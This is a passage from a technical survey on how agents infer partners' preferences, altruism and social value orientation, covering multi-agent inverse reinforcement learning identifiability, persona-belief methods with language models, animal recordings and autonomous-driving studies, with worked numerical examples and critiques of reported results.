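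Shi and colleagues prove that the separate beliefs lose no information under three conditions: the environment's dynamics don't depend on the personas, each agent's response depends only on its own persona, and the prior treats the agents as independent. The loss compared with knowing every persona then grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes. The condition on responses fails if, for example, one driver accepts whatever a friend would accept, because the evidence then concerns a pair of personas, which separate beliefs can't represent.

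The best assignment may also be the same for nearly every persona. The agents' responses then give no information about their personas, and the method can repeat that assignment for a very long time. The HARP+ variant adds a bonus for assignments where the likely personas predict different rewards. If two equally likely personas predict 0.9 and 0.3, the bonus is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 before scaling. Once one of them has a probability of 0.9, the bonus drops to 0.11.

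In the main controlled test, a program assigned three agents their contributions to a public good over 20 episodes. Each agent had one of four personas. With each of four language models, HARP+ had the lowest average loss of all methods that weren't given the personas. Another method used the same cycle but kept the belief as text. HARP+ differs from that method in both its numerical belief and the bonus, so plain HARP is the fairer comparison for judging the numerical belief alone.

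The test was also favourable, because all three conditions held by design and the true persona was always in the library. In open-ended dialogue, where nobody can check the conditions, the belief updated but the score didn't improve.

Of the methods that use language models, this one's belief behaves most like a probability, but only if the likelihoods are right. Shi and colleagues argue that later evidence outweighs a single badly scored turn, which is true of random errors, but consistent errors accumulate. If the scoring inflates one persona's likelihood by 10% on every turn, the error alone multiplies that persona's odds by almost 14,000 over 100 turns. A designer should therefore check the likelihoods against recorded actions. Of the actions given a probability of about 0.7, roughly 70% should have occurred.

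### Comparing the methods

The table includes the text-based approach because it may still be the best way to find hypotheses that nobody has listed. A designer could have a language model propose new personas and then use Bayes' rule to compute their probabilities.

| Method | Data needed | Computation | Interpretability | Unseen partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEATE | No training, but many completed tasks and a record of who completed them | Target predictions for about 100 candidates per type and partner | High: readable rules and values | Uses the listed types that have predicted best |
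| Gaussian filter | Known dynamics and both agents' inputs | A few matrix operations per sample | High: weights on costs | Works if the chosen functions can express the partner's costs |
| Particle filter with gate | No training; one observed action per round | One formula per particle and round | Medium: some parameters can't be separated | Returns to a default, but only if the particles disagree |
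| Learned encoder | Thousands to millions of observations | Heavy training, then fast predictions | Low | Good if similar to training partners, otherwise unpredictable |
| Capability estimation | Observed paths and a simulator | Simulations for each candidate capability | High: physical limits | Estimates carry over if the new task uses the same capabilities |
| Persona posterior | A written library and calibrated likelihoods | One number per persona and agent | High: written personas with probabilities | Favours the closest persona in the library |
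| Hypotheses as text | A trained language model | Model calls for each revision | Readable, but without reliable probabilities | Can write a new hypothesis |

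## Separating altruism from an agent's other preferences

Suppose robot A's partner keeps bringing it items. The partner may care about A's score, or it may simply be rewarded for carrying things. Both explanations predict the next delivery equally well, so A often doesn't need to decide between them. But their predictions differ once the situation changes. For example, if A no longer needs the items, the partner will stop bringing them if it cares about A's score but continue if it is rewarded for carrying.

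### One helpful act has many explanations

Suppose the partner repeatedly chooses whether to help a colleague. Let d be the partner's private preference for helping, measured in its own points and negative if it dislikes helping. Let g be the number of points the colleague gains. Under the logit model with β = 1, the log-odds of helping (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of helping to the chance of not helping) are d + λg.

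If the colleague gains 4 and the partner helps 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, so

d + 4λ = 2

Many pairs solve this equation. The partner may be selfish and enjoy helping (d = 2, λ = 0), or it may be an altruist that finds helping a chore (d = −2, λ = 1). It may also be malicious but so fond of the activity that it helps despite the colleague's gain (d = 6, λ = −1). Watching the same choice a thousand more times would make the 88% more precise but wouldn't rule out any of the three. λ therefore isn't *identifiable* from this choice, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't determine it. If the colleague's gain rose to 10, however, the selfish partner would still help 88% of the time, the altruist almost always, and the malicious partner about 2% of the time.

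Now suppose that a second colleague gains only 1 point from help, and the partner helps this colleague 27% of the time. The log-odds are −1, so

d + λ = −1

Subtracting this from the first equation gives 3λ = 3, so λ = 1 and d = −2. These values mean that the partner is altruistic but dislikes the work.

The estimate of λ is the difference between the two log-odds divided by the difference between the two gains. With 100 observations of each choice, its standard error is about 0.13. If the second colleague gained 3 points instead of 1, the standard error would be about 0.38, which is too large to distinguish a full altruist from a half-hearted one with much confidence.

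### Why behaviour leaves rewards open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) traces the single-agent version to Ng and Russell (2000), who noted that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Natarajan and colleagues extended it to several agents in 2010, but only for agents under one central controller.

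Interaction makes the ambiguity worse. Freihaut and Ramponi use the example of two hunters who both go for a stag. If the hunters play exact best responses, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag, and nothing about what a hunter would earn if the other went for hare. In a real Stag Hunt, hare is the better choice when the other hunter chooses hare. But the observation also fits a game that pays each hunter 2 for a joint stag, 0 if they split up and −1 if both choose hare, and in that game a hunter would go for the stag whatever the other did.

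Assuming noisy choices helps, because the frequency of each mistake reveals how much it costs. In tasks with several steps, though, some ambiguity remains even then. Suppose the discount rate γ is 0.9 and two chefs each work alone in a kitchen:

- Chef X earns 1 for taking a finished soup out of the pot.
- Chef Y earns 0.9 for filling the pot, loses 0.1 for every step it then spends leaving the pot full, and earns nothing for taking the soup out.

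If k steps pass between filling the pot and emptying it, both chefs' discounted total is 0.9ᵏ. They therefore behave identically, although one seems to love serving and the other seems to love cooking. Moving rewards between earlier and later steps like this is called *potential-based shaping*.

An observer can tell the two chefs apart if a colleague joins who often steals the soup. Chef X then has less reason to fill the pot, while Chef Y still gets its 0.9 immediately. Changing which agents an agent works with can therefore reveal its preferences, and Villin and Dimitrakakis base their method on this idea.

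### What several groups can reveal

They extend the linear altruism model to games with several steps, where agent i has the effective reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ · (average of rₖ(s, aₖ) over the other agents k)

Here s is the state of the game and rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward, which depends only on the state and the agent's own action. An agent can therefore help a colleague only by changing the state to one where the colleague can get more reward, as when one chef passes another a tomato. In the calculation above, the observer knew that help was worth 4 to one colleague and 1 to the other, but Villin and Dimitrakakis's observer has to infer these gains as well.

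They prove a series of results for agents in a quantal response equilibrium with known β:

- If the observer sees one group and already knows everybody's altruism, intrinsic rewards are still open to shaping, as with the two chefs.
- If one agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, shaping is no longer possible, but the observer may still be unable to compare that agent's rewards between states. For a selfish agent, only a constant remains unknown.
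- If every agent appears in two such groups, the observer can recover all intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter, since adding a point to every outcome changes no choice.
- The same observations also determine every altruism level exactly, even if the observer knew none of them beforehand.

If the observer doubled its estimate of one agent's altruism, it would have to halve the rewards it attributes to that agent's colleagues to keep predicting the same behaviour from the agent. But the colleagues also act on those rewards, and if the rewards were half as large, their choices would have been noisier than the ones the observer saw.

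This argument depends on all agents having the same β, which Villin and Dimitrakakis assume for simplicity. If a colleague is half as consistent as the others, the observer will think its rewards are half their true size. Anyone who helps this colleague will then look twice as altruistic as they are. A shared β of unknown size does less harm, because it cancels out of λ. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) recovers rewards and β together by assuming that the overall size of the reward parameters is known.

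The theorem requires few groups. If there is one more agent than a group has places, three groups can be enough for every agent to appear twice. For example, three chefs who work in pairs form exactly three pairs, and each chef is in two of them.

### When two groups are different enough

A *rank condition* defines "sufficiently different". For each group, the agent has a long-run value for every state, so two groups and |S| states give 2|S| unknown values. The agent's rewards are the same in both groups, which gives equations linking these values. The condition requires that the equations leave only the harmless constant undetermined. If the colleagues in the second group behave exactly like those in the first, the second group adds no new equations and the condition fails.

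Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same condition for single agents with one reward function in two environments. They also found that no number of environments is enough when part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does. For example, a chef who likes rainy days behaves the same as one who doesn't, so nobody can infer this preference from the chef's work.

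Villin and Dimitrakakis state that altruism can be identified if and only if the rank condition holds, but in their proof they argue only that the condition is sufficient. The rainy-day example suggests the condition isn't always necessary. An unknown liking for rain breaks it, but an observer could still notice that a chef passes tomatoes more often when the colleague needs them.

The condition isn't quite sufficient either. It always holds in a game with a single state, but there no action can change what the others earn, so an altruistic agent and a spiteful one with the same intrinsic rewards behave identically. The proof rules this out by taking for granted that others' expected rewards differ between states. Altruism affects behaviour only if the agent can also influence which of those states comes next.

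The condition is hard to check on real data. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, so estimated dynamics can pass the test when the true ones would fail. Rather than relying on the check, Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest collecting behaviour from whatever groups are available and using Bayesian inference, which represents any remaining ambiguity as a wide posterior distribution.

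### Two ways to estimate the rewards

The *Direct Reward Posterior* assumes equilibrium play. For each candidate set of intrinsic rewards and altruism levels, it computes the quantal response equilibrium of every group and multiplies the probabilities these equilibria assign to the observed actions. It averages over possible values of β, so the observer doesn't need to know β.

Computing an equilibrium for every candidate is slow, and in a game with several equilibria the program may find the wrong one. *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) notes that it isn't fully known when the equilibrium is unique.

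The *Policy-Oriented Reward Posterior* works in two steps:

1. Infer each agent's policy (its action probabilities in every state) from the observed actions, without considering rewards.
2. Weight each candidate set of rewards by exp(−cΔ), where Δ measures how far the inferred policies are from optimal under those rewards, and c sets how strictly the observer expects agents to be near-optimal.

The better of the two versions of Δ is the *policy stability gap*. It compares each agent's policy with the logit response to what the other agents actually do, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It sums each agent's divergences over all states and takes the largest sum. The other version uses the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy.

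The earlier choice between (6, 0) and (4, 4) shows how the weighting works. Suppose the inferred policy picks (4, 4) 88% of the time. At λ = 1, the logit response with β = 1 also picks it 88% of the time, so the gap is zero. At λ = 0.5 it picks (4, 4) half the time and the gap is 0.33, and at λ = 0 the gap is 1.52. With c = 10, the weights for λ = 1, 0.5 and 0 are 1, 0.04 and practically zero.

With the policy stability gap, this method still seems to assume a model of rationality, though more loosely, because the gap is zero only in a quantal response equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis present the method as a way to avoid such an assumption. The width of the resulting belief also depends on c. The candidate λ = 0.5 keeps its weight of 0.04 however much data the observer collects, whereas under Bayes' rule with the logit model its probability would approach zero. Like OEATE's scores, the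 weights are therefore not ordinary probabilities.

### Results in random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested both estimators on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. They had four agents, which make four possible groups of three. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split evenly across the four groups. They drew the agents' true altruism levels from the range −5 to 5.

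The table gives the mean squared error of the altruism estimates, averaged over ten runs and scaled so that random guessing scores 1. MAMQL and MA-AIRL are existing methods for multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave both methods the altruism formula and the true β, but didn't extend either method to several groups.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
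| Policies first, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policies first, gain from deviating | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

Using four groups instead of one reduced the best method's error by a factor of almost 15. The method took about 6 minutes, compared with 103 minutes for the equilibrium method.

If guessing means drawing a number uniformly from −5 to 5, its mean squared error is 16.7, and a score of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in λ. This is accurate enough to distinguish a strong altruist from a strong antagonist, but often not a selfish agent from one with λ = 1. Always estimating λ = 0 would score 0.5, so the best method did only moderately better than that when it had a single group.

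The equilibrium method scored 0.059 with one group, which doesn't fit the claim that several groups are crucial. Villin and Dimitrakakis call this performance surprisingly good. A likely reason is that all the true intrinsic rewards were either 0 or 1, and the estimators were given this range. Almost any shaping of such rewards would push some of them outside the range, so the limits alone may have removed most of the ambiguity. A real observer would rarely know these limits. If this explanation is right, the other method's poor result with one group is partly due to a weakness of the estimator and not only to a lack of information.

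In games with four players and 16 states, the equilibrium method was less reliable, and it got worse with more recordings. Villin and Dimitrakakis think fitting equilibria becomes harder with larger datasets. The groups were drawn from six agents, and as few as five groups greatly reduced the ambiguity. Adding more groups involved a trade-off, because it left fewer recordings of each.

When the prior over intrinsic rewards was almost flat, estimates of those rewards were no better than guessing, even though the theorem guarantees that enough data will identify them. Both methods also struggled when agents behaved almost randomly or almost perfectly. Perfect behaviour is hard to interpret because it shows which option an agent prefers but not by how much.

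### The kitchen task

The second experiment tested whether better estimates lead to better help. Three chefs worked in pairs in a small simulated kitchen with 3,420 states. One earned a point for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All were selfish or slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0, so they sometimes got in each other's way. Each method received 1,000 recordings, either from one pair or split across all three pairs.

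Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI agent. It maximised the replaced chef's inferred reward plus the remaining chef's inferred reward, with the second weighted by a chosen altruism level. An agent that has inferred its colleague's reward accurately should be more useful at higher altruism levels. They compared each agent with an ideal one that knew the true rewards.

With all three pairs, the AI's behaviour was close to ideal over the whole range from hostile to very altruistic, even though the recordings contained no altruistic behaviour. The error in the remaining chef's payoff was 0.025, compared with 0.330 for the same method with one pair and 0.450 for MAMQL. With MAMQL's estimates, raising the AI's altruism level didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse.

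This can happen because the AI's altruism level multiplies its estimate of what the colleague wants. Suppose a chef often stands in front of the pot to annoy the others. If the AI doesn't recognise the spite, it will conclude that the chef enjoys standing there. The more altruistic the AI is meant to be, the harder it will then work to keep the pot free for the chef, when it should be making soup.

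The kitchen game provides better evidence for the estimates of intrinsic rewards than for those of altruism. The best method's altruism error was 0.008. If random guesses were again drawn from −5 to 5, this corresponds to a typical miss of at least 0.26, which is more than the entire range of the chefs' true levels. Always answering 0 would miss by only 0.14. These errors didn't hurt the AI's performance, because the researchers set its altruism level and needed only the intrinsic rewards. They also left out the equilibrium method because it was too slow for a game of this size, so it is unknown whether it would have worked with a single pair.

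### Favourites and unknown tastes

Both experiments used simulated agents that followed the altruism formula exactly. Real partners may not apply the same λ to everyone, and they may not know each other's rewards. The two-colleague calculation shows what can go wrong in these cases.

Suppose the partner neither likes nor dislikes helping (d = 0), but has λ = 0.5 towards the first colleague and λ = −1 towards the second. The log-odds are 0 + 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 0 − 1 = −1, the same as before. An observer who assumes one λ will again conclude that the partner is an altruist with a distaste for work, when it wants the first colleague to do well and the second to do badly.

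Changing how much the *same* colleague gains from help would distinguish the universal altruist from the enemy. If the second colleague's gain rose from 1 to 4, the universal altruist would help 88% of the time and the enemy about 2%. Observing more groups doesn't automatically provide this evidence, because a new group changes both the people and the stakes.

Suppose the partner is a full altruist with d = −2 but wrongly believes that help is worth 2 to both colleagues. Its log-odds are then 0 in both cases, and an observer who knows the true gains will infer d = 0 and λ = 0. The altruist appears completely indifferent because it is misinformed. Agents are likely to make such mistakes if they judge others by themselves. Mohamed and colleagues design artificial agents that do this. When an agent can't see others' rewards, it evaluates their situation with its own reward model. To infer such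 an agent's altruism, the observer would need to use the gains the agent imagines.

Finally, the formula has only one social term. Stanley and colleagues warn that when a utility function lacks a term for a real motive, the fitted parameters can absorb that motive's effect, making the estimates stable but misleading. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, guilt about being ahead or gratitude for an earlier favour would have to appear as altruism or intrinsic reward.

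### Choosing what to observe

An observer that takes part in the interaction can create informative situations. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies this in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower gives a logit response. Its main example is a ranger patrol trying to learn what a poacher values.

Suppose the patrol spends half its time in the north and half in the south, and the poacher chooses where to go without knowing where the patrol is that day. The poacher's choices reveal only its average preference for the north. An average of +1 could mean that the preference is +1 wherever the patrol is, or that it is +4 when the patrol is in the south and −2 when it is in the north. More patrols in the north would make no difference to the first kind of poacher but would deter the second. The patrol can't tell the two kinds apart until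 it changes its routine.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, an observer that never varies its strategy can't reliably get below a certain loss, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm chooses strategies based on how much they reveal about the follower's rewards. The loss from planning with the learned rewards falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as many. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that β is known and that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

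If the observer can't vary the situation, it can still report every explanation that fits the behaviour. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) does this when its rank condition fails, by returning the set of all rewards of limited size that explain the behaviour. In the example with one colleague, if the observer knows that d is between −2 and 2, it can conclude that λ is between 0 and 1. This rules out malice, which may be all a planner needs to know.

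### Inferring rewards from recordings alone

Researchers who study animals often have only recordings and cannot simulate the environment or choose which animals meet. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. The method also handles continuous movement, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis's experiments used a limited number of states and actions.

The method describes each state by a list of learned features and gives each agent a weight for every feature. An agent's reward in a state is the weighted sum of that state's features. For each possible action, a neural network estimates the discounted future total of each feature, averaged over what the other agents are likely to do. If the estimated totals for "near food" and "near partner" are 3 and 1 for going left, and 1 and 4 for going right, an agent with weights of 1 and 0.5 values left at 3.5 and right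 at 3.

Training alternates between two objectives. One adjusts the weights and forecasts so that the recorded actions score higher than the alternatives. The other keeps the forecasts consistent over time, which means the features expected from now on should equal those of the next state plus the discounted forecast from that state.

Zhang and colleagues look for one set of rewards that is compatible with the behaviour. These may not be the true rewards, because interacting agents' rewards aren't uniquely identifiable without further assumptions. Their model has no altruism parameter. The method can represent an agent whose reward rises when its partner does well, but it doesn't separate concern for the partner from a private liking for the same state. It also assumes that each agent's expectations about the others match the others' recorded behaviour, so an agent's mistaken beliefs would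 distort its inferred rewards.

They compared the method with MA-AIRL and MAMQL in three simulated games. In the cooperative game, where two agents must cover two landmarks, the method's inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for MA-AIRL and −0.14 for MAMQL. In a mixed game, where agents could collect private gems worth 1 or a shared gem worth 6, the correlations were 0.71 for the method, 0.23 for MA-AIRL and 0.14 for MAMQL.

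The gem game also shows why good imitation is weak evidence about motives. Shared gems made up half of those collected in the recordings, 51% of those collected by agents trained with MAMQL, and 45% with Zhang and colleagues' method. By this measure alone, MAMQL matched the recordings most closely on average, but the rewards it inferred were almost unrelated to the true ones.

With continuous movement, the correlations ranged from 0.34 for the attacker in a competitive game to 0.83 in the cooperative one. In the gem game, the trained agents earned more than the recorded ones (3.98 against 3.34 on average), probably because they chose the shared gem more often. The inferred rewards may therefore have made the recorded agents look more cooperative than they were.

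Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to pairs of mice that got a reward only if both went to the same zone. Over time, one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own location, while the followers' inferred rewards rose sharply when they were close to their partners. The difference was statistically significant at the short distance tested (p = 0.026), but there were only five pairs.

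Even a selfish mouse has good reason to stay close to a partner that leads the way if it gets food only when they are together, so this behaviour shouldn't be read as affection. In principle, the method should attribute the behaviour to the food rather than to closeness. But Zhang and colleagues restricted the rewards to a sum of separate terms for the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. Such a sum can't fully represent a reward for both mice being in the same zone, so the distance term may include some of the value of the food. Recordings in which a mouse sometimes gets food without its partner would help to separate the value of food from the value of closeness.

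## Estimating drivers' concern for others on the road

A self-driving car has the same problem as robot A, except that its partners are people and it has only seconds to judge each one. The car may wait indefinitely at a busy junction if it assumes that every driver is selfish, or pull out in front of somebody who won't brake if it expects too much courtesy. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) addressed this by estimating each driver's social value orientation (SVO) from the driver's movements. They covered the whole process from learning rewards to planning, and tested the predictions on recordings of real drivers.

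### From a driver's path to an SVO

Schwarting and colleagues treat driving as a game in which drivers earn rewards for things like progress, comfort and distance from other cars. They learned these rewards by inverse reinforcement learning from NGSIM, a set of vehicle trajectories from US Highway 101. A driver's utility combines the driver's own reward with the other driver's, using the SVO angle as before. The car then repeats these steps:

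1. Observe the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars.
2. For each candidate SVO, compute the path that a driver with this SVO would take.
3. Compare these paths with the driver's actual path, and give more weight to the SVO values whose paths are closer to it.
4. Choose an SVO for the car itself, which can depend on the situation.
5. Compute a Nash equilibrium for all cars. This gives a predicted path for every other driver and a plan for the car.
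6. Carry out the car's part of the plan.

For step 3, they use a Gaussian likelihood:

L(φ) ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the predicted and actual paths, and σ sets how large a deviation counts as normal. They also derive an alternative likelihood from how close the observed path is to optimal for a given SVO. This amounts to applying the logit model to whole paths.

In step 5, Schwarting and colleagues replace each driver's optimisation problem with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy, and solve for all cars at once. The result is only locally optimal, but it keeps all the safety constraints. The car could instead let the simulated drivers respond to each other in turn until none would change course, but this may take too many rounds.

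### Turning left across traffic

Suppose the car wants to turn left and an oncoming driver approaches at 10 m/s. The model predicts that a selfish driver (0°) will keep this speed, while a prosocial one (45°) will brake at 2 m/s². The selfish driver would cover 10 m in one second and 20 m in two, and the prosocial driver 9 m and 16 m. The real driver brakes a little more gently than the model predicts for a prosocial driver, covering 9.25 m in one second and 17 m in two.

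With σ = 2 m and equal priors, the position after one second gives the prosocial hypothesis a probability of only 0.52, because the two predicted paths have barely separated. The position after two seconds gives it 0.73, or 0.98 if σ = 1 m. So σ has a similar role to the choice consistency β, and setting σ too low makes the car overconfident.

In Schwarting and colleagues' simulation of this manoeuvre, two egoistic drivers approach and don't yield. A third, altruistic driver slows down, which widens the gap ahead, and the car turns through it. A car that expected only egoistic drivers would have waited until the road was clear. The simulated drivers were programmed to follow the model, so the example shows how the method works but not whether people behave this way.

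### What the 25% refers to

Schwarting and colleagues tested three versions of their game model on 92 merges from the NGSIM data, in which human drivers joined a congested highway from a ramp. They compared these versions with a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. The table gives the mean squared position error relative to this baseline. The last column gives its square root, which is easier to interpret because it is proportional to a distance.

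| Model | Squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without interaction | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Game, all drivers selfish | 0.947 | 0.97 |
| Game, best fixed SVO | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| Game, SVO estimated online | 0.753 | 0.87 |

The paper's headline result, a 25% reduction in squared error, comes from comparing the last row with the first, so it includes the benefit of modelling interaction at all, which has nothing to do with SVO. Estimating SVO online reduces the squared error by about 20% compared with the selfish game and by about 8% compared with the best fixed SVO. When the errors are measured as distances instead of squared distances, the three reductions are about 13%, 11% and 4%.

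Schwarting and colleagues chose the "best fixed SVO" separately for each interaction, rather than using one value for all drivers. About half of the total improvement (0.126 of 0.247) comes from allowing these differences between interactions, and just over a quarter (0.068) comes from letting the SVO change during a merge. The learned rewards and the test merges come from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work on other roads.

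### Concern, caution or a late reaction

Better predictions don't prove that the fitted angle measures concern for others. Suppose that braking costs a driver 1 in lost time, gives the merging driver 2, and reduces the braking driver's own risk of a crash by an amount worth c. For any SVO angle φ between −90° and 90°, the driver brakes if

c − 1 + 2·tan φ > 0

A driver who isn't worried about a crash (c = 0) brakes only if φ is above 26.6°, but a selfish driver with c = 1.2 also brakes. An observer who uses average rewards that put c near zero will mistake this driver's caution for concern for others.

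Slow reactions can have a similar effect. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, the driver on the highway at first leaves too little room, so the estimate is egoistic. A few seconds later the driver drops back, and the estimate becomes more prosocial. It returns to egoistic when the driver closes the gap after the merge. The driver may have decided to be more considerate, or may just have noticed the merging car late. Closing the gap afterwards isn't good evidence of selfishness either, since an altruist would have no reason to keep it open once the other car was in.

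The estimate can also change when the true SVO is constant. In a simulated merge with a true value of 80°, it was inaccurate while the cars had little influence on each other, converged quickly once they interacted strongly, and drifted away again afterwards. Schwarting and colleagues acknowledge that SVO can be estimated only when the interaction matters, and their uncertainty bounds widened when it was weak. SVO therefore can't be estimated in much of ordinary driving. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* that in most driving tasks, such as keeping a lane on a highway, people mainly react to the road rather than directly to each other.

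Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already on the highway (p < 0.002). They present this as a finding about the drivers, but the difference more likely reflects the situation, because a merging driver's lane is ending. The same people merge on some occasions and make room on others, so if SVO were a stable trait, the two groups should have similar SVO distributions.

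Distinguishing caution from concern matters when the car applies its estimate to a new situation, but matters little if the car only needs to predict the next second or two. A cautious driver will brake for anyone who might cause a crash, but may not make room for somebody who can safely wait. Observing such a case would help separate caution from concern. Merges rarely provide one, because the merging driver's need for a gap and the danger of a collision both grow as the ramp runs out. The identifiability theorem in the previous section also requires seeing each agent in at least two different groups, but a car on the road often sees a driver for only a few seconds with one partner.

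### Other ways to describe social driving

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, object that SVO requires dividing rewards into one's own and the other driver's, although avoiding a collision benefits both. Their alternative, the Interaction Preference Value (IPV), is an angle θ that weighs individual rewards against group rewards:

U = cos θ · (individual reward) + sin θ · (group reward)

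The individual reward covers progress and staying on the intended path. The group reward is higher when the smallest gap between the two cars is larger and occurs later. Zhao and colleagues put both rewards on a common scale before combining them. They estimate θ by simulating drivers with many possible values of θ and averaging those values, giving more weight to those whose simulated paths better match the real one.

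This avoids having to decide whose reward should include safety, but the IPV doesn't measure altruism. At θ = 0 a driver ignores collisions, so a selfish driver who wants to avoid a crash has a positive IPV. It describes how cooperatively someone drives, whatever their motive, and that may be all a car needs for short-term prediction.

Zhao and colleagues applied their method to 613 pairs of left-turning and oncoming cars at an intersection in Shanghai. Over a horizon of 1.2 seconds, estimating the IPV reduced the average position error by 9.0% and the error at the end of the horizon by 14.5%, compared with the same model without the estimate. This comparison is fairer than the one behind the 25% figure because the two models differ only in the estimation. But they calibrated the other parameters on the same dataset, and their method runs in real time only if it plans no more than five steps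 ahead.

The estimates here also depended on the driver's role. Oncoming drivers averaged close to zero. The left-turning drivers who went first fell into a cooperative group, averaging about 15°, and a competitive group, averaging about −19°.

The competitive drivers tended to start with a larger time gap to the oncoming car (3.5 seconds compared with 2.8, p = 0.07), but the final gaps didn't differ significantly between the groups. In simulations with a large initial gap, competitive driving gained almost no time and reduced the safety margin. Zhao and colleagues suggest that drivers compete in this situation to make clear that they won't yield. If so, a negative value can reflect an attempt to signal intent rather than a wish to hold up the other driver.

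*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises two further objections to earlier work, including that of Schwarting and colleagues. One is that a single SVO scale can't distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anybody's welfare, from a selfish one, who cares a lot about their own. This seems right, because an SVO angle records only the ratio between the weights a driver gives to their own welfare and to others', not the size of those weights.

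The other objection is that drivers generally can't see each other's goals, so they can realistically take into account only each other's safety and comfort. The objection seems less convincing for merges and left turns, where the lane or an indicator often makes the goal obvious. It is more serious on an open road, where other drivers don't know which exit a car will take.

A more direct response to the confusion of motives is to estimate SVO together with a driver's personal priorities. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with Bayes' rule. It combines seven sets of weights on headway, travel time and effort with the egoistic, prosocial and competitive categories, then adds one altruistic type, whose personal weights don't matter, to give 22 hypotheses. If a driver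 drops back, the belief can be split between "prosocial" and "egoistic but likes a large headway" until later behaviour favours one.

Li and colleagues tested the predictions on 6,774 trajectories from highD, a dataset of recorded highway traffic. The mean error was below 4 m for predictions 1 to 9 seconds ahead. They then replaced 75 merging cars in the recordings with a simulated car that used their method, and all 75 merges succeeded.

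The surrounding cars in this test replayed their original movements and couldn't react to the simulated car. In one case, a driver on the highway changed lanes to make room for the person who originally merged there, and the simulated car merged as soon as it observed the lane change. The test therefore shows that the method can find gaps in real traffic, but not that it correctly predicts how people would respond to the simulated car.

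### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Most newer methods treat SVO as changing from moment to moment. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines a time-varying SVO with a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic dependencies, to infer whether a driver intends to yield. It also notes that few studies have extracted surrounding drivers' social preferences from real-world data.

*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) estimates a driver's SVO from a short history of the car's movement. It passes this estimate and the self-driving car's planned path to a diffusion model, a neural network that generates possible future paths by gradually removing noise. On NGSIM and highD recordings, Zhou and colleagues report that the method predicts more accurately than existing ones and that both the SVO estimate and the planned path helped.

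Their account of SVO is unclear, though. They assume that SVO stays constant during a short interaction, but also criticise earlier SVO methods for missing rapid changes in cooperation. They define the angle by the ratio of the group's expected reward to the driver's own, which reflects how an interaction turned out as much as what the driver wanted. A selfish driver stuck behind a lorry earns little while others may do well, so that driver would get a high angle without having helped anybody.

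In *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle*, Rong, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a changing SVO in both prediction and planning. In numerical simulations, the standard deviation of their planned trajectories was 0.78 m, compared with 1.35 to 4.56 m for two other models. The standard deviation measures how stable the plans were, not whether the SVO estimates were correct. Their cars also exchange basic safety messages by radio. Like Schwarting and colleagues, they note that SVO becomes less useful for prediction as the cars stop interacting.

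*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to real use, and it includes field tests. Its system estimates how much weight each human driver puts on individual and group rewards. It predicts the driver's next action, compares the prediction with what the driver does, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It also calculates how much each vehicle affects the traffic as a whole. In ablation studies, which remove parts of a system to see what they contribute, updating both the weights and the vehicle effects significantly improved the rate of successful cooperation.

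Fang and colleagues conclude from the field tests that the approach can be applied in the real world. But in both the field tests and the simulations, they assume that every vehicle near the bottleneck transmits its exact position and speed. A self-driving car in ordinary traffic has to measure these with its own sensors, often with errors or an obstructed view. The field tests therefore don't show that a car could estimate strangers' preferences in live traffic. The other tests with reported results used recordings or simulations.

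## Choosing actions under uncertain estimates

A self-driving car that estimates that an oncoming driver is probably considerate still has to decide whether to turn. The right choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how many decisions remain.

### From a belief to an expected value

Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), the method of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, scores each action by the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. With one partner, the score of action a is

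E(a | Ĥ) = Σ P(θ | H) · Σ π(b | Ĥ, θ) · Q(a, b | Ĥ)

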